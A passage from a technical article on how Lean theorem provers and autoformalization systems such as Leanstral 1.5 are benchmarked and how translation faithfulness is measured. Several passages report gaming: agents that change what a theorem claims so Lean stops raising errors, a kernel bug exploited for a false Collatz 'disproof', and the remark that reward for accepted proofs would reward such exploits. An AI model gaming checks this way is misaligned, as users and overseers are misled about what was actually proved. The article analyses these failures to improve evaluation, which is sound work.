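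Other statements were too easy. In one problem, the task is to find x given that √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9, and the answer is 72. The original Lean theorem required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9) and did not include the answer 72.

The test set contained 13 of the 16 unprovable statements, so no prover could have solved more than 231 of its 244 problems as originally written. Mistral must therefore have used a corrected version to reach 100%, unless it counted disproofs as solutions. It does not name a version in its announcement or model card. The version matters because a corrected statement may be provable but still easier than the original problem. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. One gives the answer in both English and Lean, while the other restores the competition's wording, so a system may have to find the answer or choose it from several options.

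They also tested systems that must translate a problem before proving it, combining Kimina-Autoformalizer, the translation model from the donut example, with several provers. The strongest pairing found proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. The score fell to 49.2% when the team gave no credit for theorems that were much easier than the competition problem. On the corrected version that includes the answers, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%. The paper's abstract gives about 36% for the original benchmark in one sentence and 40% in another, figures close to the results for two weaker provers. These models are now old, but the test shows that a proof score can count proofs of mistranslated problems.

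PutnamBench had errors as well. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), users spotted two suspicious statements that used `:=` inside the brackets introducing a theorem's variables. In Lean, this sets a default value that anyone applying the theorem can replace. For example, a theorem with `(n : ℤ := 5)` has to hold for every integer n, not just 5.

Provers later found more of these errors. Logical Intelligence reported that its system, Aleph, had produced counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements and suggested corrections, which the benchmark's team checked. According to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026), Aleph had corrected 28 problems by August, and the official dataset now includes all of the corrections. Aleph could find these mismatches because it received the English problem along with the Lean statement.

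Some of the 85 problems that Leanstral 1.5 failed to solve may therefore have been impossible as written. Mistral doesn't say in its announcement which revision of PutnamBench it used, so readers can't tell how many of the corrections were missing from its test. Such errors are common in this field. Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), in *RLMEval*, cite a rate of about 30% for ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

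### Token budgets and costs

Leanstral's PutnamBench score depends heavily on how much text the model may generate. Mistral AI reports the results as pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. With a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, the model solved 44 problems. It solved 244 with 200,000 tokens, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million. Using more computation on each problem to improve results, without retraining the model, is called test-time scaling.

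With the final increase in the token limit, from 1 million to 4 million, the agent solved 94 of the 179 remaining problems, so raising the limit was still helping. But eight attempts at that limit can use up to 32 million tokens on one problem, and the agent has to compact its conversation many times along the way.

Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, but doesn't say whether this is an average over all problems or only the solved ones. It compares this with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer problems. Leanstral's lead is uncertain, because *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5 at 87.9%, slightly above Leanstral's 87.4%. Both results could be correct if Seed-Prover solved 580 problems on an earlier, 660-problem version of the benchmark. PutnamBench has grown over time and had 640 Lean problems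 in 2024.

Goedel-Architect itself is a closer competitor on cost. It first writes a blueprint, a Lean file of definitions and lemmas leading up to the theorem. It then tries to prove the lemmas in parallel and revises the blueprint around those that fail. Its model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has open weights, as Leanstral does. Running the whole benchmark cost $294, or $0.44 per problem, and the system solved 508 problems. Chung and colleagues call this pass@1 because each problem had only one initial blueprint, though the system could revise it up to 16 times. Before any revisions, it had solved only 200 problems. Goedel-Architect's pass@1 score and Leanstral's pass@8 score therefore don't show which system made more attempts.

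Mistral compared Leanstral only with this version of Goedel-Architect. A second version, which first receives a proof in ordinary language, solved 597 problems, ten more than Leanstral, at $1.65 per solved problem. Mistral acknowledged that some higher-ranked systems receive such guidance and treated this as a different condition. On PutnamBench, however, Chung and colleagues had DeepSeek models write these proofs, so a user would not need to supply any mathematics.

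| System | Problems solved | Reported cost per problem | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect | 508 | $0.44 | One blueprint, up to 16 revisions |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | About $4 | Eight attempts, up to 4 million tokens each |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs | 597 | $1.65 (solved problems only) | Up to four attempts |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 | About $68 (solved problems only) | Limits not comparable |
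| EasyProver, October 2026 | 669 | Not compared here | No additional training |
| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 | About $74 | Limits raised in stages |

Leanstral 1.5 never led PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved 668 problems by January, six months before Mistral's announcement, and it completed the set on 25 August. Aleph's most expensive problem cost $1,468.74. The average of $74 per problem excludes money spent on incorrect problem statements before Aleph fixed them.

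In October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that EasyProver had solved 669 problems. The system gives Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 a set of Lean tools and lets it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. It needed no Lean-specific training. Ganguly and colleagues describe several established benchmarks as close to saturation, meaning that top systems solve nearly all the problems and their scores no longer distinguish them. They cite Mistral's 100% on miniF2F as an example.

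Newer benchmarks are harder but still tend to test proof and translation separately. Lean hosts the public "Lean AI formalization leaderboard", where Axiom Math's prover is first with 264 solved problems. Despite the leaderboard's name, its tasks supply a theorem already written in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ganguly and colleagues built the AEGIS benchmark from programming problems. One agent reads a problem in English and writes specifications in Lean, which EasyProver must then prove or refute unchanged. In a sample of 2,000 specifications, EasyProver proved 1,054 within 30 minutes each. That score measures the prover, so a specification that misrepresents the English problem still counts as a success if EasyProver proves it.

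In July, Mistral called Leanstral's FATE scores the best yet. Provers have improved quickly since then, so that ranking may no longer hold.

### FLTEval

Mistral AI built FLTEval from pull requests to the Fermat's Last Theorem project at Imperial College London. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared codebase. A model has to complete all the proofs in each pull request. Mistral AI specified in March that the model must also correctly define any new concepts in the pull request. Choosing a definition resembles autoformalization because both require deciding how to express an idea in Lean.

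RLMEval, an earlier benchmark by Poiroux and colleagues, also uses this project and five others, but it supplies the formal statements. In one of its two tasks, the model also receives the informal proof and must formalize it. The best model in 2025 succeeded on 10.3% of the theorems with 128 attempts, compared with 8.8% without the informal proof. Unlike FLTEval, RLMEval does not test whether models can write the project's definitions.

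How much FLTEval tests depends on how Mistral grades the definitions, which neither announcement explains. Mistral released the benchmark publicly in July, so readers should be able to inspect the method. A grader could compare a model's definition with the contributor's text, but this would reject correct definitions that are worded differently. It could require a proof that the two definitions are equivalent, which would be a strong test. Or it could check only whether the pull request's theorems hold under the new definition.

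The last method would be a weak test of definitions. Suppose a pull request introduced the concept "even" and proved that the sum of two odd integers is even. A model could define every integer as even, and the theorem would be trivially true. This definition would fail only if the pull request also contained a theorem such as "1 is not even". If FLTEval works this way, its score measures a model's ability to write proofs more than its ability to write definitions.

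The score is also hard to interpret because Mistral doesn't say how many pull requests FLTEval contains, or whether a model gets partial credit for finishing only some of a pull request's proofs. A score of 28.9 could be the percentage of pull requests the model completed or an average of partial scores.

With one attempt, Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9, up from 21.9 for the first version. With eight attempts, it scored 43.2. In its July announcement, Mistral AI reported this as an improvement from 31.9, but its March table lists 31.9 as the first version's score with 16 attempts and 31.0 as its score with eight. If the March table is right, the improvement with eight attempts was 12.2 points, slightly more than Mistral reported in July.

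A second comparison favours Leanstral. Mistral says that the score of 43.2, which took eight attempts, surpasses Claude Opus 4.6's 39.6 at one-seventh of the cost. The Opus score appears to come from a single run, because the March table gives the number of attempts for the first Leanstral's scores whenever there was more than one, and gives none for Opus. If so, Opus led by 39.6 to 28.9 with one attempt each. Leanstral is still much cheaper, since one-seventh of the $1,650 that Mistral gave for Opus is about $236, or roughly $29 per attempt. The first Leanstral cost less, at $18 per run, which suggests that the new version uses more tokens.

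Comparing eight cheap attempts with one expensive attempt is reasonable for proofs, because a user can run Leanstral eight times and keep a proof that Lean accepts. Lean can't identify the correct definition in this way, because eight different definitions of a concept may all compile. FLTEval's grader may identify the correct one, but a user working on new mathematics has no such grader and would have to read all eight. The pass@8 score may therefore overstate how useful the model is for tasks that depend on a new definition.

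FLTEval's comparisons have also quickly become dated. In September, Claude produced the complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents as largely autonomous work. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that Anthropic built on the Imperial College project as well as Mathlib. Newer models' training data may include Claude's proof. Leanstral's training data may also include some of FLTEval's solutions, since the Imperial College project develops its code in public, and Mistral doesn't say in its announcements whether it removed that code.

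## Measuring faithfulness: methods and results

Lean can check whether a translation compiles, but judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the source text. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues consider review by people who know Lean and its library the most reliable method, and they checked every translation twice. In *MathAdv* (2026), a human expert also makes the final check, after the Lean compiler, a language model and another expert have examined each statement.

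Such reviews are slow, and the reviewers often disagree. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations. Lean checks later showed that at least three translations accepted by a majority of reviewers were unfaithful, including one that was false because it left out the assumption a ≤ b.

### Proving equivalence with a reference

If an expert has already written a trusted formal statement, Lean can compare a new translation with it. The best-known test of this kind is BEq, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It tries to prove each statement from the other. Here `ref` is the trusted version and `cand` is the translation under test:

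```lean
theorem ref (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry

theorem cand (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Even (y + x) := by
  exact ref y x hy hx
```

The `sorry` lets the test assume `ref` without proving it. The test then swaps the roles and tries to prove `ref` from `cand`. The translation passes if both attempts succeed.

The test has to restrict what the proofs may use, because any two true theorems imply each other. Otherwise, Lean could prove `cand` with Mathlib's `Odd.add_odd` without using `ref`, and `cand` would count as equivalent to every theorem in the library. A rule that is too strict also fails. *SemantEq* (2026) gives the example of definitional equality, under which two expressions count as the same only if Lean can turn one into the other by calculating and replacing names with their definitions. Lean can reduce 1 + 1 = 2 to 2 = 2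 this way, but x + y = z and y + x = z would count as different statements.

BEq limits the proof steps that a 20-billion-parameter language model can choose and requires the proof to mention the other statement by name. Poiroux and colleagues replaced the model with a fixed series of tactics in BEq+, which gives the same answer every time and runs on an ordinary processor. Both restrictions can fail. According to *SemantEq*, the final tactic can sometimes complete a proof using only the library, and the test then accepts a statement that isn't equivalent. *SemantEq* therefore examines the proof term, the object that the kernel checks, to see which steps the proof actually took.

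BEq errs more often by rejecting correct translations than by accepting wrong ones. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, compared BEq with human verdicts on translations from miniF2F and ProofNet. Of the translations BEq accepted, 98% were correct on miniF2F and all were correct on ProofNet, but it accepted only 47% of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16% on ProofNet. In a separate collection of 3,752 labelled pairs, BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version that uses a single tactic.

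A failed BEq test is weak evidence against any one translation, but averages over a whole benchmark are more reliable. Poiroux and colleagues found that BEq+ correlates strongly with human judgment at the benchmark level, and *DRIFT* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.974. *DRIFT* uses BEq+ instead of language-model judges because BEq+ is deterministic and Lean checks its results.

The method also needs a correct reference. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. If a mistake changes the meaning of a reference statement, a faithful translation would fail the comparison. A theorem in a new paper usually has no reference statement.

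### Translating back into English

Back-translation works without a reference formalization. One model turns the Lean statement into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. Jana and colleagues combine it with a reference. One judge compares the Lean code with an expert's version, and another compares the back-translation with the original text. The score is −1 if the statements differ in meaning, however good the proof is. If they match, the score is 1 for a complete proof and 0.5 for one with a placeholder.

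A careful back-translation can reveal a missing assumption or a swapped quantifier, but it tends to hide Lean's conventions. The assumption `n - 5 < 0` from the earlier example translates back to "n − 5 is negative", which matches the source, but no natural number in Lean satisfies it. The faulty matrix-group statement would also translate back to almost exactly the textbook's wording.

A theorem's name or comments can also lead the model to describe what the code was supposed to state instead of what it states. The model can misdescribe correct code too, as GPT-4 sometimes did for the MMA dataset.

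### Scoring a translation part by part

LeanScorer, which *Mathesis* (2025) introduced, divides the comparison into smaller questions. A language model lists the premises and conclusions of the English problem, then rates how well the Lean statement expresses each one. The ratings are 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for a minor inconsistency and 0 for a major one. A formula known as the Sugeno fuzzy integral combines them:

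```
score = the largest value of min(t, w(t)) over the ratings t
```

Here w(t) is the total weight of the parts rated at least t, and the whole problem has a weight of 1. If every part matches perfectly, the score is 1. If one part has a minor inconsistency and the rest match perfectly, the score is at least 0.5, with the exact value depending on the weights. A threshold of 0.6 turns the score into a yes or no. Wang and colleagues rebuilt LeanScorer for *FormalRx* and got results similar to the original ones.

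A list of parts may not show how the parts fit together. If a translator swaps the quantifiers in the extreme value theorem, the compact set, the continuous function and the inequality are all still there. The developers of *FaithSieve*, Wang and colleagues, therefore added a rating for the whole statement:

```
score = √(premises × conclusion) × whole statement
```

The score is the product of the three ratings, each of which runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect conclusion cannot make up for premises that are completely wrong. A vacuous statement with perfect premises and a perfect conclusion would score only 0.2 if its overall rating were 0.2. But the ratings come from a language model, which may overlook a library convention like the one in the matrix-group example.

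For proofs, an evaluator also has to compare the order of the argument. *ProofFlow* (2025) provides 184 undergraduate theorems for this purpose, each with an informal proof divided into steps and a graph showing which steps depend on which.

In October 2026, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* introduced a more detailed method. A model receives the English statement, the passages it relies on, the Lean statement and the relevant Lean definitions. It links each phrase of the text to the code that expresses it and labels each link faithful or unfaithful. A link with nothing at one end marks a condition that the translator omitted or added. A single unfaithful link makes the whole translation unfaithful. If no link is unfaithful but the text leaves some link open to interpretation, the verdict is "undecidable".

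For example, a linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but the reference translation in ProofNet covered only the complex numbers. The method links the textbook's definition of F to the symbol ℂ in the code and labels that link unfaithful, while the links for the rest of the statement can remain faithful. The person repairing the translation then knows what to change.

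Four experts spent about eight person-months labelling 4,982 links in 460 translations, and 296 of the translations were unfaithful. They then tested eight language models on the same task. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. F1 combines the share of real defects that a model finds with the share of its reported defects that are real. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

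Context caused particular difficulty. Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved surrounding text or definitions. In a separate test, the experts removed the informal context, which made 85 statements ambiguous. The best model recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable.

### Judges and panels of judges

Most large evaluations use a simpler method, showing a language model the English and the Lean and asking whether they match. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) tested such judges on 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 89.2% correctly but accepted 17.2% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o accepted 60% of the incorrect ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model trained to write proofs, was right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

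Peng and colleagues also trained their own judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its verdict matched an expert's. After training, the model Qwen3-32B accepted 14.4% of incorrect translations, down from 24.8%, but it also rejected 11.6% of correct ones, up from 4%.

Requiring several judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each accepted 10% of unfaithful translations, both would accept the same one 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 10% of the time if their mistakes were identical. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that a large panel may therefore be little better than a small one.

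Judges also differ in strictness. *FormalScience* (2026) compared about 6,000 pairs of verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller model and found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.37. For the two strongest translators, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the translation and the smaller model rejected it in more than 95% of the disagreements. Requiring both to accept would have given almost the same results as using the smaller model alone.

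### Eight systems on 227 textbook statements

For *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so there were no reference translations. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Under the grading instructions, a 9 allows a tiny mismatch, and a 7 or 8 means a noticeable one.

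To test this rule, three reviewers assessed translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, without seeing the judges' grades. The rule's verdicts matched those of the majority of reviewers on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 82% to 96%), while LeanScorer's matched on 45. The reviewers agreed with 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances, but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the 13 rejected translations had not compiled, and the reviewers found three of the other seven faithful.

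The second judge, Gemini, made little difference, accepting 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems in the study. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, since language models tend to make similar errors. They also used BEq to compare accepted translations with expert-confirmed versions of the same statements. It proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 unsettled.

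The compile-faithfulness gap is the share of statements whose translation compiled minus the share whose translation the judges also accepted. It ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points:

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap (points) | Translation errors in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
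| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The last column excludes rejections of faithful translations and rejections caused by faulty or ambiguous textbook statements. For the agent, the column relies on human reviewers, who confirmed 54 of its 67 rejected translations as errors. For the other seven systems, Claude Opus 5.5 examined each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its classification. On 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled, this two-stage review found 47 of the 57 errors. It also flagged four of the 12 translations that the human majority considered faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of those four contained errors.

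A system can have a small gap and still translate badly. Gemini's gap is 1.3 points, but more than 70% of its translations failed to compile. Kimina-Prover's gap is 6.5 points because only 24 of its translations compiled, and 14 of those were wrong.

Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, the two models built for proving theorems, had the lowest acceptance rates, at 4.6% and 6.2%. They were supposed to write a single statement ending in `sorry`, but they often wrote proofs, malformed code or no usable statement. Their scores therefore reflect poor instruction-following as well as poor translation. Many of the wrong statements that compiled had obvious faults, such as a tautology or a placeholder definition that was always true.

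### Why compiler feedback can change the meaning

The agent could use three kinds of tools: Lean's compiler feedback, library and web search, and a first draft from Herald, a specialised translation model. Zhang and colleagues ran all eight combinations of these on every statement. The table shows how many percentage points each tool added on average:

| Tool | Compiled | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
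| Compiler feedback | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Search | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft from Herald | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Each figure averages four comparisons, one for every combination of the other two tools. For example, feedback raised the compile rate from 23.8% to 89.4% when the agent had no other tools, and from 53.3% to 87.2% when it had the other two. Earlier in the year, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reported a version with 400 theorems, in which the tools ranked in the same order. Feedback added 32.3 points of faithfulness, search 6.8 and drafts 0.9.

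Feedback thus helped far more than the other tools, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the judges' test. This is because an error message concerns the form of the code, and an agent can often remove the error by changing what the code claims. In one recorded run, the agent looked up several names related to constant polynomials, then rewrote its theorem with the condition `p.natDegree ≠ 0`, which correctly expresses that the polynomial p isn't constant. Deleting the condition would also have removed any error it caused, but the theorem would then have covered constant polynomials too.

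The faulty condition about loops described earlier may have arisen this way. Lean requires a proof that a function is continuous before it can form the image of a loop under that function, and the agent's version avoided needing this proof by never using the loop.

The agent's design made such changes more likely to survive, because a run ended as soon as Lean accepted the code. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but the program did not enforce it. With feedback available, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations from runs of one or two steps and only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably took more steps, so repeated repairs may not explain the whole difference. Still, the acceptance rate fell much less without feedback, from 34.5% to 18.9%.

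When the agent had feedback but no drafts, adding search lowered the number of translations that compiled but failed the test from 76 to 57. The agent also ran the compiler 29% less often, perhaps because it looked up names instead of guessing them. But the number of accepted translations rose only from 127 to 132, as 30 were newly accepted and 25 were lost.

Running several versions of the agent would help a user who could recognise the correct result. At least one of the eight combinations produced an accepted translation for 175 statements (77%), while the best single combination did so for 132 (58%). Checking whether the translations compile in Lean is not enough to identify the correct one, because most of them do.

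### Newer models and an older judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one attempt each. Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Opus's for 96.0%, both higher than the agent's rate. The judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83.3% for each model, compared with 20.7% for its own one-shot translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable for this test, but leaving it out had changed the earlier systems' results by at most three statements each.

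GPT-5.2 rejected 25 of Astra's compiling translations and 29 of Opus's. The two-stage review classified only 4 of these 54 as translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. In the clearest case, Opus's translation was meant to compare different group operations on a finite set, but Lean automatically used ordinary multiplication modulo n. The review attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements and 7 to both.

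In some of its errors, the judge, GPT-5.2, scored equivalent translations differently. For example, one textbook exercise assumes a property of a space X that the argument needs for a different space, Y. Opus and Astra both translated the exercise as written, but GPT-5.2 gave Opus's version a score of 10 and Astra's essentially identical version a 4, objecting that the property belonged to Y. In nine such pairs, Lean proved that the version GPT-5.2 rejected was equivalent to the version it accepted.

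A simple calculation explains why most rejections can be correct for one translator and mistaken for another. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones and wrongly accepts a fraction m of the unfaithful ones. Out of N compiling translations, eN are unfaithful, and the judge rejects e(1 − m)N of them. The other (1 − e)N are faithful, and the judge rejects (1 − e)fN of those. Dividing the correct rejections by all rejections gives:

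```
share of rejections that are real errors
    = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]
```

Now let f and m both be 10%, and take 1,000 compiling translations:

| Unfaithful translations | Correct rejections | Mistaken rejections | Real errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (e = 30%) | 270 | 70 | 270/340 = 79% |
| 100 (e = 10%) | 90 | 90 | 90/180 = 50% |
| 10 (e = 1%) | 9 | 99 | 9/108 = 8% |

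The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. As the translator improves, there are fewer errors to find, but the judge still rejects a tenth of the faithful translations, so a larger share of its rejections are wrong. Similarly, most positive results in medical screening can be false when the disease is rare.

Given these figures, the judge would accept only 90% of a perfect translator's compiling statements. GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of Astra's and 87% of Opus's, so both systems may be close to the highest score the test can give. The judge could still rank systems correctly if its error rates were the same for all of them, but differences between very good systems would be small and hard to measure.

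Simple remedies did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge and counted only the rejections that both judges made. Together, the judges still rejected all four translations with real errors, but they also wrongly rejected 29 others. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. When GPT-5.2 regraded each rejected translation five times, the majority vote accepted two of the four with real errors.

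The newer models' true error rates remain uncertain. The two-stage review had missed about one error in six on the human-labelled set. If it missed the same share here, the 54 rejections contained about five errors instead of the four it found. Opus also helped review its own work. More importantly, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, which could contain further errors. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements during training.

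### Graduate textbooks

In May 2026, Patel, Arias and colleagues reported far lower scores in *MathAtlas*. They extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. The best model, ReForm 8B, translated 9.8% of the theorems, exercises and examples into code that compiled and that a judge found faithful. On definitions, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 16.7%. It scored only 2.6% on about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of other definitions.

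Part of the difference between 9.8% and 83% comes from the models, since Patel and colleagues tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5. The texts in *MathAtlas* were also harder. Herald scored 10.1% in *Beyond Compilation* and 1.5% in *MathAtlas*, and Kimina-Autoformalizer scored 12.4% and 2.3%, although the two studies used different judges.

Gaps in Mathlib probably made the task harder. The models formalized 27.9% of definitions correctly when the library already contained the concept, and 16.8% when it did not. They also worked without compiler feedback, and fewer than 30% of each model's translations compiled.

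The benchmark presents many items without the text that surrounded them in their source. One exercise requires "two fundamental matrices" for a system of equations that appears only in an earlier example, so no model could translate it faithfully without that example. Yet giving gpt-oss-120b some of the preceding text lowered its score on definitions from 16.7% to 15.2%. In a checked sample, about a tenth of the items were incomplete or mislabeled.

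The judge was also less reliable on graduate mathematics. Patel and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter CriticLean model, which had classified 83% to 86% of translations correctly on two easier benchmarks. Here it classified 80% of definitions and 75% of statements correctly. GPT-5.2 did better, with 86% and 80%, but the researchers considered it too expensive for the full benchmark.

When most translations are wrong, a judge's false acceptances matter more than its false rejections. Suppose only 10% of the compiling translations are faithful, and f and m are again 10%. Out of 1,000 compiling translations, the judge would accept 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so half of the accepted translations would be unfaithful. The lowest scores in *MathAtlas* could therefore be too high.

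### What the results suggest about Leanstral

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well Leanstral 1.5 translates statements on its own. The benchmarks Mistral AI reported do not measure this, and the scores Jana and colleagues give for AIPROVER do not isolate Leanstral's contribution to the system.

The low scores of Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover show that a model can be good at proving theorems and still be very poor at stating them, so Leanstral's proof results cannot replace a translation score. The two models' scores do not predict how Leanstral would score, because they are older models that often failed to follow the prompt, while Mistral trained Leanstral to carry out longer tasks with tools.

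The results for the GPT-5.2 agent are more relevant, because Leanstral also reads Lean's error messages and revises its code. Leanstral would probably produce many translations that compile, including some with the wrong meaning. We can't predict from this experiment how many would be wrong, because the agent's gap varied with the model even though the tools were the same. It was 29.5 points with GPT-5.2, 26.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

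Leanstral could also try to prove and disprove its drafts, which the GPT-5.2 agent was told not to do. But this would mainly expose translations that are false.

Testing Leanstral directly would be straightforward, because its weights are available and Zhang and colleagues released their 227 statements, evaluation scripts and judge instructions. Someone would still have to review the rejected translations, and preferably a sample of the accepted ones, to distinguish Leanstral's errors from the judges' errors.

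## What a machine-checked proof guarantees about AI-written mathematics and code

Judging a translation takes someone who understands both the English and the Lean, while checking a finished proof takes only a computer. People therefore often treat Lean's acceptance of a proof as the end of the matter. But the step from "Lean accepted it" to "the claim holds" relies on four premises, and on a fifth if the claim is about software:

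| Premise | What supports it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts only valid proofs | A small program, public testing and independent checkers | Whether to trust the checkers |
| The proof uses only permitted axioms | Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on | Which axioms to permit |
| The theorem proved is the one that was set | A program compares the submission with a target file | Little, if the prover could not alter the target |
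| That theorem implies the intended claim | Readers review the statement and its definitions | Almost everything |
| For code, the Lean model matches the program that runs | Translation tools, compilers and tests | Whether to trust the tools and any hand-written models |

If any of these premises is false, Lean can accept a proof although the claim itself is false.

### The kernel and the axioms

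The kernel is small enough for experts to study, and anyone can write another program that does the same job, such as nanoda. Lean's kernel has still had serious bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a flaw in the kernel. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they issued a fix one hour after receiving a formal report.

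Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of one can accept a proof of any statement. The damage is limited in practice, because people can recheck existing proofs with the corrected kernel and other checkers. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have this bug, although it had recently had a different one. The September release from Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness problems, which adversarial testing with AI had uncovered. Training that rewards models for accepted proofs would also reward them for exploiting a bug, but the same models can help developers find the bugs first.

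Most Lean proofs use no axioms beyond three standard ones, which most mathematicians accept. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4 in a construction of the fractions. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection without specifying how.

A complete proof can still depend on nonstandard axioms through the results it cites. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested coding agents on 100 theorems from 11 software-verification projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Lwin's system solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 88 of the proofs relied on the standard axioms alone. Some of the projects' own lemmas contain `sorry` or rely on the result of running compiled code instead of a kernel check, and a proof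 that cites such a lemma depends on the same unchecked step.

### SafeVerify and the target file

Suppose a user asks a model to prove that the sum of two odd integers is even and receives a file that Lean accepts. The file might still prove something else. Comparing the text of the requested theorem with the text of the one in the file can't rule this out, because the model's file could define `Even` differently. SafeVerify, which Mistral adapted for Leanstral's training, therefore compares what Lean stored after processing the code.

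*SafeVerify* takes two compiled files. The target file contains the theorems to prove, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission contains the finished versions. According to its documentation, the program replays both files, sending each definition and theorem through the kernel again. It then checks that every theorem statement and finished definition in the target reappears unchanged in the submission, and that no definition replaces a theorem.

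SafeVerify allows a submission to use only Lean's three standard axioms. It also rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, labels that exempt a function from some of Lean's checks, such as the check that it always finishes.

The replay does not cover imported libraries unless the user modifies the script. Being allowed to fill in unfinished definitions also gives the prover more freedom than the target's author may expect. If a finished definition g uses an unfinished definition f, the submission may change the contents of both.

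In the example, SafeVerify would reject a proof about ℚ because its statement differs from the target's. But if the target itself were about ℚ, SafeVerify would accept a proof of the trivial theorem and reject a correct proof about the integers. SafeVerify checks a proof against the target file, but it doesn't check whether that file states the intended theorem.

The target statement can come from an expert, a benchmark or another model. If Leanstral translates a user's sentence into Lean and then proves the translated statement, the target is Leanstral's own translation. Comparing the proved statement with that target would show only that the statement didn't change between translation and proof.

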